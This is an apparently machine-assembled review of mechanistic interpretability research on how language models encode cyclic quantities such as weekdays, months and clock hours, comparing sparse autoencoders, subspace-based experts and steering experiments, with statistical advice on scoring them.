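Their test on calendar dates is the most relevant here. They embedded all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", with one of the models, Google's gemini-embedding-2. In the largest autoencoder, they identified twelve features related to months. They recorded each feature's activation on each date and applied PCA to the resulting 366-by-12 table. The yearly cycle appeared, as it did in the original embeddings. The calculation didn't use the decoder directions, so the cycle must come entirely from which features are active and how strongly.

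Twelve features that each responded equally to every date in one month, and to nothing else, could not produce this result, because all months would be equally far apart. The cycle requires features that overlap, such as a February feature that also responds weakly to dates in January and March. If each feature responds to its two neighbouring months at just a fifth of its full strength, the first two principal components follow the yearly cycle, although they explain only a third of the variance. Without overlap, any two components would explain 18%.

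Peng and colleagues chose the twelve features by exploratory inspection, so the experiment shows that a suitable set exists, but not that a blind search would find it. They studied only embedding models and suggest studying the residual stream next.

Weaker support comes from an exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, posted online. It used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs at several layers instead of reconstructing one activation. The study prompted the model with questions about which day comes a certain number of days after another. The days of the week formed a ring in the raw activations at layer 20, in the transcoder's features and in the model's output probabilities, and the ring looked cleanest in the features.

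Part of that advantage arose because the raw activations had a large shared component, which made all seven days look similar. Subtracting the average made the difference much smaller, although only the features had positive similarities between all neighbouring days and negative ones between all others. The days were spaced no more evenly in the features than in the raw activations. The largest gap between neighbouring days took up 28% of the ring in the features and 25% in the activations, while even spacing would give 14%. The study describes the features as the result of a matrix multiplication and an added offset. If no threshold followed, they are a linear function of the activations, so one would expect a ring. Either way, a ring across all the features doesn't show how many of them are needed to form it.

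### Where the two readings differ

Both sides agree that the circle is preserved in the joint activity of many features, and that a single feature usually reveals only part of it. The twelve overlapping month features could illustrate either theory. The two sides disagree about whether the circle or the features are more basic. Bhalla and colleagues treat the features as a partly arbitrary division of the circle, while Peng and colleagues hold that the circle arises from the features, because those for neighbouring months tend to be active together.

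The two groups measured different kinds of stability, so their results may not conflict. Bhalla and colleagues compared different designs of autoencoder on a language model and found that decoder directions matched poorly. Peng and colleagues compared different sizes of one design on embedding models and found many matches, counting any two directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Twelve directions evenly spaced around a plane have a similarity of 0.87 with their neighbours, so the January feature of one autoencoder could pass as a match for the February feature of another. Activations also matched for 60% to 66% of the features, which is harder to explain by confusion between neighbours, but these figures cover the whole dictionary and may not apply to cyclic variables.

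The atomic theory's proofs don't cover a perfect circle either, because they require the strengths of features that are active together to vary freely. On a circle of fixed radius, the cosine determines the size of the sine, so the two strengths can't vary independently. They can vary more freely if the distance from the centre also varies, and this same change made the toy autoencoders stop tiling. Whether an autoencoder finds a few stable directions for a circle may therefore depend partly on how much the strength of the representation varies from text to text.

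Weekdays and months are poor cases for deciding between the theories, because language already divides them into seven and twelve named parts, and either theory can predict a feature for each name. Clock times in minutes would be a better test. Autoencoders trained from different seeds should place their peaks at the same times of day if the features are basic units. If the features are tiles on a continuous circle, the peaks should shift between seeds while the circle stays the same. Round times such as noon would need separate treatment, because people mention them more often and features could peak there under either theory.

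## Scoring experts with several dimensions instead of single features

Ordinary SAEs divide a circle among many features partly because each feature has only one direction. Some newer autoencoders instead use units called experts, each of which spans a small subspace and can hold the whole circle. This makes a circle easier to find but the scores harder to interpret. On the seven weekdays, a three-dimensional expert with random responses has an expected decoding R² of 0.5, which is the most a single feature can reach even if it follows a perfect wave.

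### SMixAE and two meanings of "expert"

Francel introduced SMixAE in 2026 to look for curved shapes in language models. It consists of K experts that share a decoder. Each expert compresses the activation into a bottleneck of a few non-negative numbers, whose norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) measures how strongly the expert responds. SMixAE keeps the experts with large norms, sets the others to zero, and uses the shared decoder to rebuild the activation from the remaining bottlenecks.

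A weekday expert would have a large norm whenever a text mentions a day, and the relative values of its bottleneck numbers would show which day. An ordinary SAE feature has only one number for both.

Because an expert's activations, like those of SAE features, cannot be negative, two of them can reach only a wedge of the plane. An expert therefore needs at least three to represent a circle around zero.

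Switch SAEs also have "experts", but these are whole dictionaries of one-dimensional features. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, a learned gate sends each activation to one of these dictionaries, which allows training far more features with the same computation. The method in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) activates several dictionaries at once and rescales their features to reduce duplication. Scoring a whole expert of this kind would be pointless, because with thousands of features it could fit seven weekday averages perfectly whatever the features represented, so the unit to score in a Switch SAE is still a single feature or a small group of features.

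### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces a design called SASA, which divides the dictionary into K groups of r directions each. For an activation x, group k computes r numbers, which can be positive or negative:

p_k = E_k x

SASA keeps the s groups with the largest norms and adds up their contributions D_k p_k to rebuild x. Within an active group, the entries of p_k have no sparsity penalty, so using two directions counts the same toward sparsity as using one.

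The loss adds a rank penalty to the squared reconstruction error:

λ Σ ‖D_k E_k‖_*

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The penalty therefore discourages a group from using unnecessary directions. In a test on synthetic data, it reduced the effective number of dimensions from 7.1 to 4.2 in groups for one-dimensional features, while groups for eight-dimensional features kept 7.9. The penalty removed some of the unnecessary dimensions in this test, but it didn't reduce each group to exactly the number of dimensions in its feature.

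The paper's argument for groups starts with how many single directions are needed to represent a shape. If only one direction can be active at a time, the number needed to cover a circle grows in proportion to the accuracy required. For example, to reconstruct every point on the circle with an error of at most 10% of the radius, an autoencoder needs 16 directions if activations can be negative, or 32 if they can't. If two directions can be active together and activations can be negative, two directions are enough.

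A recovery theorem then gives conditions under which minimizing SASA's loss assigns a feature to a single group. It covers one feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions (a circle when d is 2). If each group has at least d directions, if only one group can be active, and if λ is below t²/d, then every solution with the lowest loss uses a single group whose directions span the feature's subspace. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds such a solution, and it doesn't cover activations that combine several features.

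The theorem also doesn't cover seven separate weekdays, because its proof requires the data in every group that receives any to vary in all d directions. A group that receives only Mondays has data in just one direction. The preference for a single group probably still holds when λ is small, since the penalty is then roughly λ for each direction in use. The total penalty would be about 2λ for one group covering the whole week and about 7λ for seven groups covering one day each.

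### What SASA finds in the calendar

The main GPT-2 version of SASA has 4,096 groups of six directions, and 20 groups are active on each token. The ordinary SAEs used for comparison have the same total of 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active features, matching SASA's 120 active coordinates. SASA reconstructs slightly less well. On a scale where 100% means the language model predicts text as well as it does with its original activations, SASA scores 98.7% and the ordinary SAEs score 99.6–99.7%.

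In one test, researchers selected units that detect a family of words, such as weekdays or months, and trained a linear classifier on those units to predict which member of the family was present. The classifier could use either one SASA group or up to six SAE features. Across ten families, average accuracy was 86.2% with SASA and 68.9% with the best ordinary SAE.

Limiting both sides to six numbers makes the comparison much fairer, but the way units were selected may still favour SASA. The researchers chose units by their F1 score for detecting the whole family, which combines the share of the family that a unit catches with the share of its activations that are correct. A perfect Monday feature catches only a seventh of weekday mentions, so its F1 is 0.25. A general weekday feature that catches every mention but is wrong half the time it activates has an F1 of 0.67. The general feature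 would therefore rank higher, even though six perfect single-day features could identify all seven days, with the seventh indicated by none of them activating.

A separate test measured absorption, which occurs when a concept's main features are weak or inactive and other features represent it instead. Across the same ten families, mean absorption was 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for the best ordinary SAE. SASA's absorption rose to 43.4% when its groups had two directions instead of six. Two directions are enough to span a circle's plane, so most of SASA's advantage seems to come from the other four. The test also scored each SASA group as one unit but scored SAE features individually.

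In Mistral 7B, the average positions of the twelve months within one SASA group form a complete ring in calendar order. This version has groups of eight directions. Among units selected for their response to month names, two groups accounted for 67% of the total group norm on those names, while the top twelve features of an ordinary SAE accounted for 28% of its activation. The two groups contain 16 directions, so comparing two groups with twelve features overstates how much more compact SASA is.

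An expert may also encode more than one cyclic variable. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each of which occupies its own region of the group's six dimensions. Even if this group ranked first for weekdays, calling it a weekday expert would be wrong. A researcher should score each expert on several variables before naming it.

Interventions on Mistral show that the groups affect the output. On prompts whose next word should be a month, removing the component in the selected group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. The same intervention for weekdays lowered the total from 90.0% to 45.2%. On other prompts, adding a vector from the month group raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% at the higher of two strengths, while random vectors of the same size raised it to only 5.9%. Because these figures are totals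 over all twelve months or all seven days, they show that the group promotes the category, but not that its angle determines which month or day the model names. Testing the angle would require moving the activation around the ring inside the group's subspace.

### Block-sparse featurizers and a test with known shapes

*Structuring Sparsity* develops nearly the same idea for image models under the name block-sparse featurizers. A block is a group of b directions, and all three of its designs rebuild the activation from a few active blocks. The "vanilla" design has a separate encoder and decoder and keeps the blocks with the largest norms. The Grassmannian design makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The Group Lasso design shrinks every block towards zero:

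z → max(1 − τ/‖z‖, 0) z

Here z holds the block's b numbers and τ is a threshold. A block with a norm below τ becomes zero, and a block with a larger norm shrinks but keeps its direction. The phase of a circle centred on zero depends only on direction, so shrinking the block doesn't change the phase.

The researchers tested whether these designs recover the right shapes on synthetic activations, which they built by adding up points from a few known shapes, including circles, spheres and tori. They matched each shape to the block that best predicted whether the shape was present, then measured the share of the shape's variance that the block reconstructed. With perfect knowledge of the shapes, the score would have been 0.99.

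| Method | R² per block | R² after the researchers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE improved when the researchers allowed negative values in the bottleneck and kept a fixed number of experts with the largest norms. This fits the wedge argument, although they made both changes at once. The SAE's score partly reflects the size of the unit being scored. If each shape was matched to a single feature, that feature could reconstruct at most half the variance of a centred circle, or a third for a sphere, however well the SAE had learned the shape. A matched group of SAE features would have been a better comparison.

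The mixture of factor analysers comes from *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which trained these models on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A mixture of factor analysers describes activation space as a set of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of local variation. The paper reports that steering with these regions often works better than steering with SAE features, so the low score above doesn't mean the method is useless for language models.

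*Structuring Sparsity* attributes the low score to the model being a mixture, which assumes that each activation comes from one region. If several regions are plausible, the model averages them with weights that add up to one and represent uncertainty about which region is responsible. But a text about a warm Tuesday contains both a weekday and a temperature. Giving each a weight of one half would reconstruct both at half strength, and giving one the full weight would lose the other. The model could learn separate regions for combinations such as warm Tuesdays and cold Tuesdays, but then no region would contain the weekday circle by itself. Adding the regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised the score to 0.88. The researchers call this a heuristic because the sum no longer follows from the model's assumptions.

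They also tested a real cyclic variable, the orientation of curves in images. Researchers had already found neurons and SAE features in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each respond to a narrow range of orientations. A single Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active at every orientation from 0° to 360°. The first harmonic explained 59% of the variance in the block's contribution, the second 18% and the third 12%.

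The block holds the complete circle even though the first harmonic accounts for a low share of its variance. The harmonics lie in separate planes, so a regression can recover the angle from the first plane alone. A researcher who required 80% of the variance to follow one cycle would wrongly reject the block.

In another test, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around them. They then ranked the blocks of a featurizer trained on DINOv3, a more recent image model, by how closely each block's contribution varied with the lighting. Two blocks stood out, one for the amount of sunlight on the object and one for the amount of shadow, and both were active for all twelve objects. A ranking for clock time could likewise require an expert to respond to the hour in every sentence template and every way of writing the time.

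According to the paper, block sparsity would probably be a poor match for language if applied directly. SASA's month ring shows that blocks can recover at least some cyclic structure in a language model, but it is a favourable case because researchers already knew that Mistral had a month circle at that layer.

### How well a random expert fits

Ranking experts by how well they represent the phase requires a score for several numbers at once. The decoding regression is the natural choice because it predicts the cosine and sine from all b bottleneck numbers. Its R² also doesn't depend on the choice of axes within an expert, whereas the periodic fit of a single bottleneck number does. That choice is arbitrary in SASA and the block-sparse featurizers. They select groups by norm alone, so rotating a group's internal axes changes neither the selection nor the reconstruction.

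Decoding R² rises with the number of dimensions even when an expert's responses are random. Suppose a researcher averages the bottleneck over prompts for each of n times and subtracts the overall mean. The values of the cosine at those times then form one direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions. An expert with b random coordinates spans a random b-dimensional part of that space, and the regression recovers whatever portion of the cosine lies inside it. The expected share of the variance is

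b/(n − 1)

for any b up to n − 1, and the same is true of the sine. For a three-dimensional expert and seven weekdays, this is 3/6, or 0.5. A six-dimensional expert always scores 1 unless some of its dimensions are redundant.

The highest score among thousands of experts is much higher than the average. For three dimensions and normally distributed noise, the probability that the mean R² for the cosine and sine exceeds r is

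(n − 3)(1 − r)^(n−4)

when r is at least 0.5. The table gives the average score of a noise unit, followed by the score that one noise unit in 4,096 exceeds.

| Number of averages | Single feature | Three-dimensional expert | Six-dimensional expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (weekdays) | 0.17; 0.49 | 0.50; 0.96 | 1; 1 |
| 12 (months) | 0.09; 0.42 | 0.27; 0.73 | 0.55; 0.93 |
| 24 (hours) | 0.04; 0.27 | 0.13; 0.43 | 0.26; 0.60 |

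Among 4,096 three-dimensional experts with random responses, about 16 would score above 0.9 on weekdays. A score that high could therefore be due to chance, even if it looks far better than that of the best single feature. On hours, the same score would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Researchers should be careful about using a smaller b because an expert has weak dimensions. In DINOv3, blocks with up to 16 directions used only about three effective dimensions on average. But least squares can give a weak coordinate a large weight, so that coordinate can still improve the fit to a handful of averages. To use b = 3 in the correction, researchers should also limit the regression to the three strongest dimensions, chosen without using the time labels.

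Subtracting the expected score and rescaling gives the adjusted R²:

(R² − b/(n − 1)) / (1 − b/(n − 1))

This adjustment makes the average noise score zero for every b below n − 1, but it doesn't make experts and single features comparable. For weekdays, a single feature that follows a perfect wave has an adjusted score of only 0.4, because it can represent only one of the circle's two coordinates. The adjustment also doesn't account for choosing the best of thousands of units.

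Applying the encoding regression to the expert's whole decoded contribution gives a useful second score. For random responses, the expected score is 2/(n − 1), as for a single unit, whatever the number of dimensions. An expert that represents the seven days of the week by equally distant, unrelated codes has a decoding R² of 1 but an encoding R² of 1/3. A perfect circle scores 1 on both. When decoding is good and encoding is poor, the unexplained variance may come from unrelated codes or from higher harmonics, as in the curve block. Splitting the variance into harmonics and comparing it with shuffled labels can help to distinguish these cases.

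### Coverage

An expert's bottleneck contains information only when the expert is active, but scoring it on those prompts alone can give a very limited expert a perfect score. Suppose a two-dimensional expert is active only on Saturday, Sunday and Monday. Its averages for the three days will usually form a triangle, and a regression can map the corners of any triangle exactly onto three points of a circle. The decoding R² is then 1, even if the expert doesn't encode the order of the week. In the chance formula, n has to be the number of times at which the expert is active.

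Coverage, the share of prompts on which the expert is active, needs to be calculated separately for each hour, day or month. An overall coverage of 71% could mean that the expert is inactive on two in seven prompts for each day of the week, or that it is active on every prompt for Monday to Friday and on none for the weekend. Only the first expert can represent the full cycle.

Counting inactive prompts as zeros combines fit and coverage in one score. If an expert represents a perfect circle but is active on a random half of the prompts for each day, its decoding R² is 1 on the active prompts and 0.5 on all prompts. If it represents Monday to Friday perfectly but is inactive at weekends, its score on all prompts is about 0.80, which is higher than its coverage because the regression can partly predict the weekend from the expert's inactivity. The score on all prompts can be high even when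 part of the circle is missing, so it should appear next to the coverage for each day.

An expert can have low coverage even when it encodes the time, because SASA keeps only the strongest groups. A weekday group can drop out when a sentence contains many other strong concepts. Separately scoring the group's values from before selection shows whether the loss comes from the encoder or from competition with other groups.

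### A fair comparison with SAE features

The fairest comparison for a three-dimensional expert is a group of three SAE features. But letting the researcher choose the three features that best predict the hour would give the SAE an unfair advantage, because a dictionary of 24,576 features contains about 2.5 trillion possible triples. If all the features were noise, we would still expect one triple to have an R² above 0.79 on 24 hourly averages. Among 4,096 three-dimensional noise experts, we would expect one to have an R² above 0.43.

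The researcher should therefore form the groups before using any time labels. Bhalla and colleagues showed that features active on the same tokens can reveal a shared shape, so the researcher could group features by their co-activation on ordinary text. If each group must contain exactly three features, some circles will be split, because an SAE may need more than three to tile them. It makes sense to report a second result with larger groups, alongside experts with the same number of dimensions. Restricted R² can show how many features a known circle needs, but it uses the shape itself to choose them, so it is better for describing a circle than for searching blindly for one.

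The two autoencoders should also read the same layer, train on the same text, and have equal numbers of decoder directions and active coordinates. SASA's GPT-2 experiments come close to this. Even then, the researcher should report reconstruction quality, because one autoencoder may have cleaner experts only because it leaves out information that the other retains.

Fitting on even hours and testing on odd ones is especially useful for experts, because their extra dimensions make a good fit on the even hours less informative. An expert that merely distinguishes the hours should do no better than guessing on the odd ones. This test is impossible for a six-dimensional expert on days of the week, because leaving out even one day leaves only six averages to fit the regression's seven coefficients.

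The shuffling test for single units also corrects for choosing the best of K experts or feature groups. Each method needs its own null distribution, made up of the highest held-out score from each shuffle. Otherwise, comparing more groups than experts would favour the groups, and the experts' additional dimensions would favour the experts.

If the best expert beats its shuffled scores but the matched groups of SAE features don't beat theirs, the expert has made the cycle easier to find. If both beat their shuffled scores with similar fits and coverage, the SAE holds the same information, and the expert's advantage is that it keeps that information in one unit instead of splitting it across several features.

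## Whether the weekday circle holds the time of day

A good fit to the seven days doesn't show whether the weekday circle also represents the times between them. Gupta and colleagues tested this directly in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model represents the hour almost entirely outside the circle. Two results had seemed to support the idea that the circle holds hours too. Time passes continuously through the week, so a model could place Tuesday evening a little further round than Tuesday morning.

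### Two signs of a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues, who discovered the weekday circle, found one sign that it holds the time of day. When they put "very early" or "very late" before a weekday, the weekday's activation in Mistral 7B moved towards the previous or the next day, respectively.

The other came from steering. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They read the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations of questions with the same answer, then drew a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) through the seven averages.

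A second curve was drawn through the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Once each probability is replaced by its square root, the straight-line distance between two lists is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gave some of the remaining probability to the days next to the right answer. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. For months the figures were 0.89 and 0.53.

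Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from each day to every other day in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line between two such days, it tended to jump from one to the other. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they calculated

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

at each step, where p is the steered output and q is the nearest point on the output curve. The total over the 50 steps was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. The comparison is slightly uneven, because steering along the curve changed only the components of the activation that varied most between questions, while steering in a straight line replaced all of it.

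They also worked backwards, choosing a series of outputs along the output curve and searching numerically for activations that would produce them. The search began from a straight line, but the resulting paths followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. This is the stronger result because the search did not use the activation curve.

None of this shows that the points between days have a meaning of their own. The curve passes exactly through the average activation for each day, so steering along it should make the model name the days in turn even if the points between them mean nothing. The backwards search also had to produce Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday, which favours paths that pass near those days. A smooth change between neighbouring days is also unsurprising at layer 28, because few layers remain to alter the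 activation and a blend of Tuesday and Wednesday is therefore likely to give a blend of the two answers. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test times of day.

### Steering in an early layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the steering much earlier in the model. They used everyday sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and fitted the same kind of curve to the seven average activations at the weekday token in layer 2. They call this curve the ring. To move a sentence about day s to position u on the ring, they replaced its activation a with

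x = a + σ(u) − c

where σ(u) is the chosen point on the ring and c is the average activation for day s. The sentence therefore keeps whatever else distinguishes it from the average. They measured the effects at the final full stop.

If later layers use the ring as a continuous quantity, equal steps around it should change the output by roughly equal amounts. Instead, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. This difference grew from layer to layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28, the output changed much more evenly around the ring.

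The questions about adding days gave the same pattern. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The first intervention acts on a circle for the day in the question, and the second acts on a different circle for the answer. Steering the question circle gave the expected answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never from layer 22 onwards. Steering the answer circle never worked before layer 18 but worked 83% of the time by layer 31. This shift is consistent with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the same model computes the sum at layer 18. The smooth steering of Wurgaft and colleagues therefore reflects how the model expresses an answer it has already computed, and is little evidence of how it represents the day it was given.

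### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues also mapped how sensitive the model is to small changes at each point on and around the ring. Earlier studies found that activations from ordinary text tend to sit on plateaus, where a small change has little effect on later layers, with steeper regions between them. If the space between Tuesday and Wednesday were a normal part of the representation, a small change there should have about as little effect as one near the days.

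The measure comes from the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each number at layer 28 changes when each number at layer 2 changes slightly. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, summarises the sensitivity in all directions as one number. Gupta and colleagues computed this norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. The norm had seven low points, one at each weekday, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes.

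The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between the days than at them, for points on the ring.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

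The large figures in the top row show that later layers sort positions on the ring into seven days. They don't show that the positions between days are abnormal, because any system that distinguishes Tuesday from Wednesday has to change its response somewhere between them. The other rows test this more directly, because a change at right angles to the ring doesn't bring the activation closer to another day. In those rows, the effect is 9% in Llama, 25% in Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL. The evidence that positions between days are abnormal is therefore much weaker than the evidence that later layers sort positions into seven days, and it comes from two of the three models.

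The steps might also arise simply because the vocabulary contains seven weekday names. Moving around the ring strongly changes the logits of those names, even in sentences where the next word is very unlikely to be a weekday. When Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output, the signal became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of tokens and were clearest in tokens unrelated to weekdays. Weekday names therefore explain much of the effect, but not all of it.

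Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. They also studied only one concept, the day of the week, which language already divides into seven parts. A continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

### Clock times on seven days

The more direct test is to give the model a time and see where the activation falls. Gupta and colleagues used the prompt "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the weekday token. The time has to come before the weekday because a model that processes text from left to right can't use later words.

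PCA separated time of day from weekday almost completely. The first component explained 19.5% of the variance, and 99% of the variance along it was between hours. The second and third components, which explained 13.5% and 11.5%, contained the weekday circle and varied mainly between days. Gupta and colleagues report that 99.8% of the variation among the hours' average activations lay outside the weekday plane.

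The 99.8% figure can't rule out a continuous ring. Suppose a later hour rotated all seven days a little further around the circle. Their average would stay at the centre, because rotating points around their own average doesn't move that average. So if each hour's average covers all seven days, it can't reveal a rotation, however large. The 99.8% does show that the hour has a large effect of its own, in directions almost unrelated to the weekday plane.

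The high share of between-day variance in the plane doesn't settle whether the circle holds the time of day either. If the hours of each day were spread evenly over that day's seventh of the circle, 93% of the variance in the plane would still be between days.

The angles are much better evidence. For each prompt, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the activation had turned from the average for its day. Early times turned it towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the largest turn for any clock time was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. On an evenly spaced weekly clock with noon at the centre of each day, a time close to midnight should turn the activation by almost 26°. The largest turn was a quarter of that, equivalent to about three hours.

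"Very rainy" and "notably dusty", which have nothing to do with time, turned the activation about as far as "early evening" and "late evening" did. A small rotation may therefore be a general side effect of adding words before a weekday. Still, the turns for early and late times were consistent in direction, which suggests that they carry a little information about the hour. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

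### Steering along the ring and away from it

To test whether the weekday circle holds the time of day, Gupta and colleagues used prompts that would lead the model to predict an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time, including "7pm", "7 p.m." and "19:00". The predicted hour was the circular mean, which averages the times as points on a 24-hour clock. They kept 12 of 32 sentence openings, dropping those whose predictions were already concentrated on one hour. Combining the 12 openings with the seven days gave 84 prompts.

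They then changed the activation at the weekday token in three ways, repeating the test at each layer from 2 to 28:

- along the ring, up to halfway towards the next or previous day
- along the average difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the part that points along the ring
- in a random direction at right angles to the ring.

All three changes had the same size at a given layer and step.

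If the angle encoded the time of day, moving it halfway to the next day would shift the predicted hour by 12 hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. Moving along the random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. Moving along the "late–early" direction made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign, and the effect was consistent across all 12 sentence openings.

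The last result matters most for interpreting the null result because it shows that the model was still using information about time at the weekday token, that a change could be measured with these prompts, and that a step of this size was large enough to cause one. Without it, the lack of an effect along the ring could have meant that the method didn't work. The reported changes are averages, so some predictions could have moved earlier while others moved later, but only if those shifts cancelled almost exactly at every layer and step size.

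Gupta and colleagues ran this test in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues first saw the shifts, although they did repeat the sensitivity measurements there. They also steered only one token in one kind of sentence. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the small rotation does not affect Llama's hour predictions.

### Uncertain days

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent a text that leaves open which of the two days it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the two days, their order and how strongly the sentence favoured one, then read the activation at the final full stop.

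The activations stayed close to the spokes of the two named days. As the sentence became less certain, they moved inwards along one spoke. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius for the most certain sentences to 0.43 for an even split. The typical distance from the nearest spoke barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.22 days. When the sentence favoured the other named day, 76–95% of activations lined up with that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, however, the two spokes were too close together to separate cleanly.

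Averaging all the activations together would have hidden that they form two groups. Suppose half the activations for "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday" lie at Monday's position and half at Wednesday's. Their average lies in Tuesday's direction, at 62% of the ring's radius. A researcher who looked only at the average could conclude that the model represents this uncertainty as a weak Tuesday, although no sentence has an activation there. Gupta and colleagues avoided this mistake by separating the two groups before averaging.

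Wurgaft and colleagues found a related arrangement in Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model. They prompted it to add between 1 and 20 days to a weekday, and it became less certain as the number grew. Averages for 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days formed a series of weekday circles, stacked roughly like a cylinder. Steering around the first three circles produced the days in order, with the probability spread more widely on each successive circle. The two experiments used different prompts and models, but in both, the angle indicates the day and greater uncertainty corresponds to a move to a smaller or separate circle.

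### Weekdays in ordinary text

Prompts written for an experiment could miss some other meaning of the positions between days, so Gupta and colleagues turned to short excerpts ending in a weekday that they had taken from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They used 16,879 of these excerpts to find the weekday plane and examined the other 32,799.

Activations fell in the gaps between weekdays mostly because the context shifted the whole ring sideways, moving all seven days equally. Before correcting for these shifts, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. To remove the shifts, Gupta and colleagues took the seven versions of each excerpt, one for each weekday, and subtracted their average. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven separate clusters. A rotation of the ring would have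 remained after the subtraction, but they found little sign of one.

This is good evidence that context in general doesn't rotate the ring, but weaker evidence about the time of day, because many of the excerpts probably don't mention a time. English writers also often put the time after the day, as in "Monday at 9 p.m.", and later words can't affect the activation at "Monday".

### A high score for a shift that does nothing

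The small rotation shows how a periodic fit can mislead even when it measures something real. Suppose the angle moved steadily from 6.3° towards the previous day at 00:00 to 6.3° towards the next day at 23:00. If a unit followed the activation's position along the ring near Wednesday, its own activation would rise almost linearly through that day. A ramp over 24 hours has a periodic fit of 0.61, slightly above the score that only one noise unit in 16,384 exceeds.

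The unit would therefore pass as a promising candidate for time of day. It would also do well on fresh sentences if the shift is systematic, and more prompts would make the result more statistically significant. But its total change over the day would be only 0.22 of the ring's radius, a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days. R² doesn't depend on the size of the activation, so it wouldn't show how small this change is. If the unit follows only the position on the ring, the steering result implies that changing it would have practically no effect on the hour Llama predicts.

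The same unit could also look useless if the researcher averaged each hour over all seven days, because the rotation would cancel and leave no daily wave to fit. A report of a periodic fit for hours therefore needs to state whether the researcher held the weekday fixed, and to give the wave's amplitude alongside its R². Dividing that amplitude by the unit's change from one weekday to the next would show that this unit mainly encodes the day.

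Phrases such as "very rainy" are also a useful control, because they test whether the activation varies with time by more than any added words would cause. Shuffling the hours tests only whether the activation varies with time by more than chance, and this unit would pass that test.

### Whether hours have a circle of their own

The hour could still lie on a separate 24-hour circle outside the weekday plane. Gupta and colleagues didn't set out to test this. They plotted the hours as a curve with open ends and did not report whether 23:00 lies next to 00:00. Their steering along the "late–early" direction shows that the model uses time information that lies outside the weekday circle, but a straight scale from early to late could produce the same effect.

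Their PCA does limit the possible shape. Hours spaced evenly around a circle vary equally along two perpendicular directions, so they should produce two components of similar size. Here the first component followed the hour and explained 19.5% of the variance, but the next two followed the weekday, so a second component for the hour could explain at most 11.5%. If the hours form a loop at this token, its width is at most 77% of its length. The hours could also form an open arc.

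A better test would add a fixed vector that points towards 18:00 on the circle and compare how predictions of 14:00 and 22:00 change. If the time of day is encoded as a circle, the 14:00 prediction should become later and the 22:00 prediction earlier. If it is encoded as a line from early to late, both should become later.

The closest existing test is the clock task that Feucht and colleagues gave the same model, with questions such as "It is currently 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?" They recovered a circle for the hour at the token that names it, searching in five principal components. With 24 unrelated codes, the expected R² would be only 5/23, or 0.22, so a good fit there is stronger evidence of a circle than it is for weekdays.

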